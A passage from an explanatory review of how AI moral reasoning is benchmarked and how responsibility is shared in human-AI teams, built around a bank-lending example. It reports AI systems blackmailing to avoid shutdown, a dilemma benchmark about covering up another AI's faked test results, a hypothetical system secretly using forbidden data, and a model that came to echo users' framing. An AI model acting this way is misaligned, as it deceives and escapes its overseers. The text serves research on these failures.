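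They think two things are missing. One is epistemic justification, meaning good enough reason to believe that the output is morally right. If 60% of people think a bank should put accuracy ahead of equal treatment, that is evidence of what they believe, but they may all be wrong. The other is political legitimacy, which would give the remaining 40% a reason to accept the decision even though they think it is wrong. People who lose an election can have such a reason because they had a say and can try again. Most people have no comparable say in how a company trains its model, and a rejected loan applicant may never learn that there was a survey.

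The best reply is to stop relying on aggregation alone. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats aligning AI with human values as a problem of governance. He argues that institutions have to keep judging whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs, as circumstances change. People affected by a system need ways to challenge its goals and the standards used to evaluate it. On this view, a survey can inform a decision, but the decision's legitimacy comes from a process in which people who disagree can object and sometimes change the outcome.

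This answers the objection about legitimacy well, since democracies make controversial laws in much the same way. It helps less with the other objection, because a fair process can still reach the wrong answer, although mistakes are more likely to be corrected when people can appeal. It also depends on institutions that may not exist. LaCroix himself notes that in predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least access to ways of correcting the system's behaviour.

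For the lending system, the regulator could publish the three groups' rankings, explain why it chose one value over the others, and let rejected applicants challenge both the decision in their own case and the rule. It would need to record those challenges, because a one-time survey could not show whether people still accepted the rule after some of them were denied loans under it.

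## Scoring the ethics of an AI system

Once a regulator has chosen a rule for the bank's lending system, someone has to check whether the system follows it. Researchers in AI ethics often use a benchmark, which *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) describes as a dataset combined with a metric for comparing models on a task. In a moral benchmark, the dataset contains cases for the model to judge, usually with a reference label for marking each answer.

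### From cases to a score

Building a moral benchmark takes four steps, and at each one the researcher assumes something about human judgement.

| Step | Example from the lending case | Assumption about human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Collect cases | Write 500 short descriptions of loan decisions | A few sentences contain everything people need to reach a judgement |
| Obtain reference labels | Ask five people whether each decision was wrong and keep the majority answer | Everyone is judging the same thing, and people outside the majority are mistaken |
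| Prompt the model | Ask "Was this wrong?" and allow only yes or no | A judgement is a verdict that does not depend on how the question is put |
| Score the answers | Count how often the model matches the label | People who reach the same verdict have judged equally well, whatever their reasons |

Short cases leave out a great deal. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. Of these, 66 used a fixed set of cases, more than half used artificial dilemmas, and only 14 used cases from real life. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than in writing. The label people give a written case may therefore differ from the judgement they would make in the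 situation itself.

The source of the labels matters too. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 datasets and traced the sources of the cases and the labels separately. Both came from websites, scholars, laypeople or AI models. For the Scruples dataset, for example, researchers took stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong, and used the votes as labels. Such votes are closer to judgements of blame than to norm judgements, so a model that predicts them well may still be poor at identifying what is permitted.

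Datasets also reuse one another's material. Clausen and colleagues list only 18 of the 45 as independent, and most of the rest derive from Scruples, ETHICS or Social-Chem-101. Five benchmarks may test a model on some of the same Reddit posts, so good scores on all five are not five separate pieces of evidence. The posts may also have been in the model's training data.

### ETHICS and Delphi

In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a set of short scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and everyday morality. Paid online workers wrote most of them, with instructions to reflect what a typical American would think. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the team discarded those that produced too much disagreement. ETHICS therefore measures how well a model predicts answers that most of these workers would find obvious.

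This is a reasonable way to catch a model that approves of plain cruelty. But it cannot show how a model handles contested cases, because the team removed them. Clausen and colleagues also object that the team relied on anonymous workers to turn moral theories such as utilitarianism into test questions. They think some of the resulting scenarios concern etiquette or personal preference more than morality.

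Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released later in 2021, was a language model trained to give moral judgements. Given a description of a situation, it generated a free-text judgement; given a moral statement, it output agreement or disagreement; and given two actions, it selected one as more acceptable. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as bad. Its training data combined five earlier datasets, including ETHICS, and three of the five drew largely or entirely on Reddit.

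Some of Delphi's answers were not about morality. Its answer for someone with a soy allergy drinking soy milk was "bad", which is a judgement about health. Its answer for both Mormons and pregnant women drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", although the first prohibition is religious and the second is medical. As Malle's research on badness ratings would suggest, people call many things bad without judging them morally, and a model trained on their answers will reproduce that usage.

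Talat and colleagues raised a deeper objection, that Delphi turned an average of past opinions into prescriptions for new cases. Its developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics, meaning that it captured what people think. At best, such a model predicts how the people who supplied the labels would have answered at that time. But Delphi's output was "It's wrong", a judgement about how people should behave, rather than a report that most annotators would disapprove of the act.

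Talat and colleagues compare averaging moral judgements with a contest where many people guessed an ox's weight. The average guess was very close to the true weight, which the organisers could check on a scale. No such check exists for an average moral judgement, and some majorities are wrong. Talat and colleagues give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. They also argue that societies improve their morals through disagreement, as they did over slavery, and that a model's output gives people nobody to argue with.

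Delphi's developers could have answered part of this objection by changing the output to something like "72% of our annotators called this wrong". That description would have been honest, but the problem would have remained for anyone who used the percentage to decide what to do.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose 100 annotators judge ten acts, and for each act 70 say it was wrong and 30 say it was not. A model that answers "wrong" every time scores 100% against the majority labels, but it contradicts 300 of the 1,000 individual answers.

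Now compare it with a model that answers "wrong" at random 70% of the time.

| | Always answers "wrong" | Answers "wrong" 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 100% | 70% |
| Matches a randomly chosen annotator | 70% | 58% |
| Share of "wrong" answers (annotators: 70%) | 100% | 70% |

The second model reproduces the annotators' disagreement exactly but gets a much lower score. It would still be a poor advisor, since its answer to any one person would depend on chance. A better test would ask the model what share of people would call each act wrong and measure how far its estimate is from 70%.

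The score also doesn't show who disagrees. If the same 30 people dissent every time, perhaps because they share a religion, the model contradicts them on all ten acts and never contradicts anyone else. If a different 30 dissent each time, it contradicts everyone about three times in ten. Benchmark developers could publish each annotator's answers under an anonymous number so that others can tell these cases apart.

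Small panels add another source of error. If 70% of the population would call an act wrong, a majority of five randomly chosen people will say "not wrong" about 16% of the time. A model that always gave the population's majority view would then score only about 84%. Clausen and colleagues recommend calling such scores "agreement" instead of "accuracy", which would at least make clear that a model has matched some people's opinions.

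### Scoring reasons as well as verdicts

A lending system might refuse an applicant because his income is too low to repay the loan, or because of the neighbourhood he lives in. If the reference answer is "refuse", the system is marked correct in both cases. Snoswell and colleagues found that all but one of the 69 papers tested verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer. Only 39% assessed the quality of the model's reasoning.

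None of the papers tested whether the stated reasons had led to the verdict. Haidt raised the same doubt about people, who he thinks often judge first and look for reasons afterwards. A researcher can investigate this in a model by changing the case. If the system's stated reason for refusing an applicant is two missed payments, she can delete them and ask again. A second refusal would suggest that the stated reason was not decisive, though an unstated reason might also have been sufficient for the first refusal.

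Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, argue that researchers have confused two tasks. They call one the moral value problem. Given a question *q* and a population *π*, the model has to predict the distribution of people's judgements *j*:

*P(j | q, π)*

In the moral norm problem, the model receives a question and a moral theory. It must give a judgement and a justification that validly derives the judgement from the theory's principles and the relevant facts of the case. A model can predict public opinion well and fail at this task, or the reverse. For example, it might correctly predict that most people would accept a bank's use of postcodes but fail to conclude that a rule against indirect discrimination forbids it.

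According to Kierans and colleagues, researchers often test the first ability and draw conclusions about the second. Some give models questionnaires about moral concerns that were written for humans. The results might show that a model treats harm as important, but utilitarians and followers of the philosopher Immanuel Kant both care about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, while a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, even to reduce the total harm.

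Scoring the reasoning directly also has problems. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, gives a model points for meeting criteria written for each scenario, and adjusts for length so that long answers have no advantage. Kierans and colleagues point out that a model can then score well with a brief answer that mentions the right considerations without showing how it weighed them. They recommend scoring the deliberation and the decision separately.

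They also want experts to build shared datasets of what each moral theory requires. This would make results easier to compare, since a model can currently do well on one team's version of consequentialism and badly on another's. However, experts disagree about what their theories imply, so these labels would also hide disagreement unless the datasets recorded it. Studies that shared a dataset would also repeat its mistakes, as has happened with ETHICS.

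### Noticing what matters

Whoever writes a typical test case has already selected the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. A bank's system would instead receive a long file in which one line shows that an applicant's missed payments coincided with a stay in hospital. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out such facts moral sensitivity. They found only one paper in which researchers gave models a raw stream of information and left them to find what was morally relevant.

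In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in two experiments with six language models from 2024 and early 2025. The models and a group of laypeople read 12 cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people in each experiment then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

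The first experiment used cases from published datasets. Four of the six models did better than the laypeople at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five tasks. For the second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases, removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these cases, three models did worse than the laypeople at identifying relevant features, and two did worse at weighting them. The models still roughly matched the laypeople at explaining their reasons and reaching conclusions.

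The differences were modest. Kilov and colleagues estimated each model's ability on a scale where a gap of *β* between two sets of answers means that judges prefer the first with probability:

*1 ÷ (1 + e^−β)*

GPT-4o had the highest score for identifying features in the first experiment. It scored 0.33 above the laypeople, so judges would prefer its answer to a layperson's about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest score for identifying features in the second experiment. It scored 0.35 below the laypeople, so judges would prefer its answer about 41% of the time.

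The reversal suggests that published cases make models look better than they are, but it does not show why. Unlike the old cases, the new ones contained irrelevant details and were absent from the models' training data, and either difference could explain the reversal. Kilov and colleagues could separate these explanations by testing the new cases without the irrelevant details. They also compared the best human answer to each case with each model's first answer, which favoured the humans in both experiments. Developers have since replaced all six models, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about current systems.

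It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise moral sensitivity. They rated answers by professional philosophers no higher than those by laypeople. On average, about 73% of the judges agreed on which answer was better, but with roughly ten judges for each comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 62%. Researchers could avoid relying on such ratings by planting specific facts in a long file and counting how many the model mentions, though they would still have to decide which facts matter.

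### Ranking a model's values from its choices

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIRiskDilemmas, a benchmark of 3,000 dilemmas that an AI system might face, with no correct answers. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has been manipulating test results. Shutting the other AI down would halt clinical trials that are helping terminally ill patients. The model has to decide whether to hide the deception in its report.

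Chiu and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model, to write the dilemmas and to label each option with the values that support it, from a list of 16. If a model being tested decides to report the deception, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. The researchers ranked the values from thousands of these results, using the Elo rating system from chess.

The rankings inferred from the models' choices differed from those the models gave when asked directly which of two values mattered more. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th out of 16 when asked, but first in their choices. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude, so the models' statements were a poor guide to their choices. With only 16 values, correlations of this size could easily be chance, so the results do not show that the models' choices reversed their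 stated priorities.

Some differences between models had clear practical consequences. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay but has instructions to grade only technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to alert a human, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

Chiu and colleagues hope that these rankings can warn of dangerous behaviour. Actions labelled with truthfulness were 78% less likely than other actions to be labelled as power-seeking. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels, so some of these links may come from how it uses the words. A comparison with HarmBench, a separate test of harmful behaviour, is more informative. Across 28 models, those that ranked privacy higher tended to be safer (correlation of 0.51), and those that ranked care higher tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16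 values had significant correlations, when chance would produce about one. However, many of the models came from the same few companies and probably had similar training, so they are not 28 independent cases.

The benchmark still depends on human judgement, even though it uses no reference labels. The 16 values came mainly from documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave. Human raters checked the value labels for 5% of the dilemmas and mostly agreed with them. A team that started from another list of values could rank the same choices differently.

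### Decisive but pliable

Researchers can also avoid reference labels by testing whether a model's answers are consistent. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) showed why this is not enough. They trained a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family to argue about moral dilemmas, expecting better arguments to lead to better judgements.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments for each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned moral theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded those the model had judged better. The researchers tested the trained model on three existing benchmarks.

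| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but it took the storyteller's side about as often as before, even when researchers retold the conflict from the other person's point of view. It also accepted users' framing more often and became worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will rely on the easiest premise, which is whatever the user has just said.

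The researchers trained only one small model, so larger models may behave differently, and they ran each version of the training only once. The model also scored its own acceptance of the user's framing, although a larger model's scores changed in the same direction. Putting four worked examples in the untrained model's prompt had a similar effect without any training. Swapping the options then changed only 2.1% of verdicts, but the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

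A loan officer who asks such a model about "this obviously unreliable applicant" could get the same confident but wrong answer every time, for the same reason. Tests of consistency should therefore change the user's description as well as the order of the options.

### Whether ethics can be benchmarked

Travis LaCroix has argued that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake, because dilemmas have no right answer by design. Philosophers use them to bring out conflicts between theories and intuitions. In both the trolley and the footbridge dilemmas, a utilitarian would sacrifice one person to save five, while a Kantian would at least refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge. A benchmark developer has to decide which theory is right before marking either answer correct, and philosophers have not settled that question.

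This argument applies to anyone who treats the Moral Machine's results as correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni imagine a company that trains a car on those results, scores well against them and advertises the car as more ethical than a competitor's. The score would show only that the car's choices match those of the people who used the website. The argument does not apply to uses of dilemmas that require no correct answer, such as Chiu and colleagues' study of what a model prioritizes.

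LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that nobody can benchmark ethics, even with easier cases. A benchmark needs a ground truth, so the developers of an ethics benchmark assume that there are moral facts and that people can discover them. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, while others hold that they are all false. If there are no moral facts, a benchmark can measure agreement with opinions or conventions, but not whether a system is ethical.

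LaCroix and Luccioni add that a benchmark would fail even if moral facts existed. The world contains far more situations than any dataset, and rare ones can have terrible results. In an unfamiliar situation, a chess program may lose a game, but an autonomous weapon may kill someone. They would prefer researchers to talk about values rather than ethics, because researchers would then have to say whose values they mean.

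The argument from moral facts shows that benchmark developers take a controversial assumption for granted. It does not show that the assumption is false, and LaCroix and Luccioni do not claim that it is. The argument from rare situations applies to almost any safety test. A driving test is useful even though the examiner cannot test a learner on every road. Similarly, a bad benchmark score can reveal a fault in a system, even though a good score cannot prove that the system is ethical. If a lending system rates refusing people because of their ethnicity as acceptable, a bank can reject the system without first settling the nature of moral facts.

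### Measuring narrower capacities

A common reply is to measure more specific abilities instead of "ethics". Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing whether a model is reasonable in the way people in a diverse society expect one another to be. A reasonable model would reach verdicts within an acceptable range, give adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. Clausen and colleagues recommend measuring consistency and certainty. The table shows how the bank could test four such abilities.

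| Ability | Test | What a pass would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Treating like cases alike | Change only the applicant's surname | Whether the decision is fair to anyone |
| Noticing relevant facts | Include evidence in a long file that postcodes reveal ethnicity | Whether the system will avoid using them |
| Applying a stated rule | Give the system the bank's lending rules and new cases | Whether the rules are good |
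| Estimating disagreement | Ask what share of the public would object, and compare the answer with a survey | Whether the public is right |

None of these tests requires knowing the moral truth, and LaCroix and Luccioni could accept most of them as tests of stated values. The "acceptable range" is harder to defend, because someone still has to decide which verdicts fall outside it. But people who disagree about the best answer can often agree on which answers are unacceptable, so the range may be easier to justify than a single label. The bank should report the four results separately, because an average could hide that a system applies rules perfectly but never notices when they are relevant.

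### Answering a question and doing a task

People do not always act on their moral judgements, and an AI model's answers may not match its behaviour either. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks such as ETHICS test whether a model states the correct judgement, not whether it acts well during a complex task. They cite simulations from 2025 in which researchers gave AI systems ordinary business goals. Some systems used blackmail to avoid being shut down, and described this as unethical in their written reasoning.

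A question such as "Is this wrong?" makes the moral problem explicit. In a task, the model has to detect the problem while pursuing another goal, and acting well may make that goal harder to reach. Only two of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed used interactive situations in which earlier choices affect later ones.

Nguyen and colleagues came closer to testing action by telling three small models to choose what to do in 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. They had first trained some versions of the models on social rules from Social-Chem-101 and others on rewritten rules that encouraged self-interest. The versions trained on the rewritten rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, while the original models cited safety. Instructions at the start of a conversation could also produce or suppress self-interested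 justifications. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its instructions, so a bank that writes its own instructions needs to test the system again.

The models in this experiment still only named an action, but observing real actions would not avoid the problem of reference labels. Nguyen and colleagues treated keeping the user's secret as the safe choice, but someone whose partner is hiding large debts might disagree. Nguyen and colleagues also note that following a norm can cause harm, as when an honest assistant reveals a friend's secret. Researchers should therefore record separately what the system did, which norm it followed or broke, and who was harmed.

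The bank could give the lending system a realistic task, such as reducing unpaid loans by a tenth, and access to postcodes that it is not supposed to use, then check the logs to see whether it used them. Suppose the system's answers describe using postcodes as wrong in all 100 conversations about the subject, but it uses them in 12 of 100 tasks. A benchmark made up only of questions would give it a perfect score. The bank should also run the task without the target for unpaid loans. If the system uses postcodes just as often, pressure to meet the target is probably not the cause, and the bank should check whether the system recognises that the rule applies to its own work.

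## Measuring moral choice and responsibility in human-AI teams

In practice, the bank's lending system would probably work with a loan officer who could follow or overrule its recommendations. Researchers who study such teams measure at least four things.

| What researchers measure | Example with the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Choice made with AI input | Does she refuse an applicant after the system recommends it? |
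| Felt responsibility | How responsible does she feel for the refusal? |
| Assigned responsibility | How responsible do other people think she is? |
| Willingness to delegate | Would she let the system decide without her? |

Whether someone delegates a decision to an AI system, how responsible they feel for it, and how much others blame them are separate measures, and one doesn't reliably predict the others. For example, an officer might let the system decide because she doesn't want to feel responsible, but everyone else might still blame her.

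### Choices made with AI advice

People can agree with a system without being influenced by it. Suppose 70% of officers working alone would refuse an applicant, and 80% refuse after the system recommends refusal. Most officers agree with the system, but its advice raised refusals by only 10 percentage points. To measure influence, researchers need a comparison group that receives no advice. They also need a group that receives the same advice from a person, since people may respond to advice regardless of its source.

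Wolff found in a dissertation that moral advice from an AI changed people's choices about as much as advice from a human. Across nine sacrificial dilemmas, deontological advice made people more likely to follow a moral rule, while utilitarian advice had little effect.

Moral influence can also be hard to distinguish from help with arithmetic. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) asked 31 Belgian military cadets to play drone operators. If they left an enemy alone, five allies would die. If they attacked, they might kill some of the 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. With 20 allies at risk and a 20% chance of death, an attack would kill four allies on average, so the system recommended it. At 30%, the average rose to six, so the system recommended holding fire.

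Cadets made the choice with the lowest expected loss in 95.8% of trials when the system recommended an option, 92.6% when it only displayed the risk, and 94.1% when it did neither. Only the difference between the recommendation and risk-display conditions was significant. A cadet who followed a recommendation may have changed her mind about risking allies, or may just have trusted the calculation.

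Studies test moral choice better when some of the AI's advice is bad. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers decided whether to bomb a position, and some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants with AI support were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, though time pressure did not increase this effect. The Australian Army Research Centre, however, describes simulated battlefield experiments in which an AI vision system made no significant difference to decisions to shoot in simple situations, where participants trusted what they saw themselves.

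### Responsibility for a lending mistake

Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when her teammate is an AI, in four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member lending team that had made a mistake, but they weren't told which member had caused it. The teammate was an AI system for half of the participants and a human colleague for the others. Higher scores in the table mean that participants assigned more responsibility to the human they were judging.

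| Experiment | People | Mistake | Human judged | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client information | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | (same) | Filing error | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
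| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | Jo, an employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | (same) | Discrimination | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper's summary table gives 65.6 instead of 64.6 for the falsification case, but only 64.6 fits the overall 12.15-point effect that Nyilasy and colleagues report for that experiment. All the differences were significant, though only just in the first experiment (p = .036). The seriousness of the mistake had no clear effect.

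The fourth experiment also shows why researchers should not use people's judgements of themselves to estimate how they would judge others. Participants assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less than they assigned Jo in the same position. Their scores for themselves do not quite measure felt responsibility either, because they only imagined working at the bank.

### What a shared slider hides

According to the paper's appendix, the first experiment's slider also ran from "You" to the AI system or the colleague, although the main text labels its ends differently. Participants in all four experiments could therefore give one teammate more responsibility only by giving the other less.

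Suppose a participant has a separate rating in mind for each teammate and places the slider in proportion:

*slider score = 100 × officer's rating ÷ (officer's rating + teammate's rating)*

| Teammate | Officer's rating | Teammate's rating | Slider score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Colleague | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| AI | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| AI | 40 | 20 | 67 |

A slider that divides responsibility between two teammates records the same even split for a participant who would rate both at 60 and one who would rate both at 40, although the second holds both teammates less responsible. If an AI rated 30 replaces one of two officers rated 60, the other officer's slider score rises by 17 points, from 50 to 67, even though her own rating has not changed. Her score would rise by the same amount if her rating fell to 40 and the AI was rated 20. The experiments therefore show that people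 assign the human a larger share of responsibility when her teammate is an AI, but not that they hold her more responsible than they would in an all-human team.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could help prevent responsibility gaps, in which nobody is responsible for a harm. A shared slider cannot test this, because the two shares always add up to 100.

Some people also refuse to blame machines at all, as the train experiments showed, and on a shared slider they can express this only by assigning all the blame to the human. If 30% of participants did so and the rest chose the midpoint, the average would be 65 and the standard deviation 22.9, close to the actual figures of 64.6 and 22.7 in the falsification case. Many other patterns of answers would fit those figures too, but Nyilasy and colleagues published their data, so anyone can check how many participants chose that end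 of the scale.

The last three experiments averaged participants' answers to three slider questions about whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. The first question is about causation and the third is about sanctions, while "responsible" in the second is ambiguous. A participant might think the AI caused the mistake but that only a person can be punished, and this difference would be lost in the average.

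### Whether autonomy explains the effect

Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they believe an AI has less autonomy, or freedom to decide how to act. In the second experiment, participants used six more shared sliders to show which teammate had more freedom, independence and choice. The employee's score was 17.62 points higher with an AI teammate than with a human one. Each additional point of autonomy went with 0.30 points of responsibility, so autonomy could account for:

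*17.62 × 0.30 ≈ 5.3 of the 12.15 points*

This is a little under half of the effect. But the calculation assumes that beliefs about autonomy influence judgements of responsibility. Participants rated responsibility first, so some may have said the employee had more freedom in order to justify the answer they had just given. Anyone who tended to move every slider towards the human would also have strengthened the link between autonomy and responsibility.

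The fourth experiment tested another explanation, that people assign less responsibility to an AI because they think it has less of a mind. Participants did think the AI had less of a mind, but this did not explain why they assigned it less responsibility. However, they rated the teammate's mind separately on a seven-point scale, while they rated autonomy with sliders similar to those for responsibility. This similarity may be part of the reason autonomy looked like the better explanation. Researchers could test autonomy more directly by telling half the participants that the officer was not allowed to overrule the system.

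Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their experiments (publish their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting data), so readers cannot tell which analyses they had planned. This matters more for the first experiment and the analysis of autonomy than for the main effect in the other three experiments, which was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Leaving an overseer one option

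Separate ratings can reveal information that a shared slider does not capture. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. They watched ten short flights, each with an emergency such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and an AI disabled none, two, four or five of them, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

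In the last flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how morally responsible they, the AI and its developer were. Those with only one possible action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. Having more than two options made no significant difference.

Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues summarise the AI's ratings as unchanged too, although they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six options (p < .02). If participants had divided responsibility on a shared slider, any fall in their own share would have looked like a shift towards the AI or its developer. Separate ratings allow for the possibility that some of the responsibility went to nobody.

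Participants with one option also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood the situation less well. Their lower sense of responsibility seems reasonable, since they had almost no control, but participants with six options could not have prevented the last crash either. Felt responsibility therefore depended on perceived rather than actual control. A designer could exploit this by offering several useless options, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

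Their results also show why a designer might remove options anyway. Over the first nine flights, participants with one option made better decisions than everyone else, because the AI never disabled the correct action.

### Timing a key press and asking about responsibility

Some researchers avoid asking people how responsible they feel, because people may give the answer that makes them look good. They instead measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something through one's own voluntary actions. The usual implicit measure relies on intentional binding, people's tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were.

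In the drone experiment by Salatino and colleagues, the cadets confirmed a choice, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and estimated the delay. The researchers subtracted each estimate from the average delay of 500 milliseconds, so an estimate of 350 gives a score of 150. A higher score means a shorter perceived delay and, in theory, a stronger sense of agency.

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a later experiment by the same group, in which cadets worked without an AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. Implicit agency was higher in morally difficult trials than in trials without a moral conflict. Stated responsibility was lower when cadets worked with either AI than when they worked without one. Because these results come from different comparisons, they do not show that AI support raised implicit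 agency while lowering stated responsibility.

The 2023 experiment allows a more direct comparison. Stated responsibility, on a scale from −100 to 100, averaged 84 without AI support and 59 with recommendations, while implicit agency did not change significantly. If both measured the same thing, one would expect AI support to affect them similarly. But the cadets rated their responsibility only once per block of 45 trials and estimated the delay after every trial, so the timing of the questions may explain some of the difference.

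The measures probably capture related but different things. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* also reports that implicit and explicit agency diverged in virtual reality. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* treats responsibility as a relatively high-level idea of oneself acting in a social context. On this view, a cadet could clearly feel that she pressed the button and still think her commander was responsible for the attack.

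It is also uncertain how well perceived delays measure agency. In the 2023 experiment, implicit agency was lower in morally difficult trials, the opposite of the 2025 result. Difficult decisions also took about twice as long as easy ones, and people may judge time differently when they are still thinking about a decision. *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency* calls the reliability of such estimates unclear. Some researchers reduce the problem by first measuring how accurately each person judges the timing of a key press or a tone alone, as in *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*. Until the results are more consistent, researchers studying responsibility should ask participants about it directly and report implicit agency separately.

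### Handing over a moral decision

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) measured willingness to delegate by giving participants a real decision. Participants could donate $5 for a mosquito net for one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. They could also delegate the choice to either another participant or an AI, depending on their randomly assigned group. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

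In the first study, with 800 people, mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to a human. In a larger study in Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a human. These results are surprising because people usually say that machines should not make moral decisions, though someone may hold that view in general and still want help with a difficult choice of her own.

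The larger study also included groups who made only a hypothetical choice.

| Delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Human | 15.9% | 20.7% |

The gap between the AI and the human was nearly 14 points with real donations but only 5 with hypothetical ones. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people use AI to avoid responsibility, and that responsibility weighs more heavily when the consequences are real. However, participants in the hypothetical groups knew they would never have to choose a charity, even if they declined to delegate, so the groups differed in effort as well as in consequences.

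Participants' explanations in the first study give less support to this conclusion. Of the 68 people who delegated to the AI, 13 mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 12 of the 27 who delegated to a human. Each group contained about 400 people, so this reason was about equally common in both. The main difference was that 30 people expected the AI to make a better decision, while only one expected this of the human.

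Hüholt and Szech suspect that some of this confidence is self-serving. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities at 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate only to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so prior differences in opinion are unlikely to explain the pattern. However, the effect is small, and people who face a real decision may simply think harder about what an AI can do.

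People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to the AI. But they had chosen to delegate, and people who wanted less responsibility may have been more likely to make that choice. Researchers could separate cause from effect by taking the decision away from some participants at random and then asking how responsible they feel.

Delegation can also serve self-interest. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and another person, and those who involved an AI gave away less. In the donation experiments, by contrast, participants gained no money from either choice. A study of delegation should therefore record what participants stand to gain.

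### Letting an agent allocate decisions

A team can also divide decisions by moral sensitivity. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested this with 72 people in a simulated firefighting task. Each person worked with two AI agents, one after the other. The agents scored each decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6, kept the less sensitive decisions and passed the rest to the participant, who could override the allocation.

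For example, suppose an agent has to decide whether to send firefighters to rescue someone far from the source of a fire. The building is dangerously hot and will collapse in 40 minutes. The formula for this decision gives:

*6.47 − 0.050 × 40 = 4.47*

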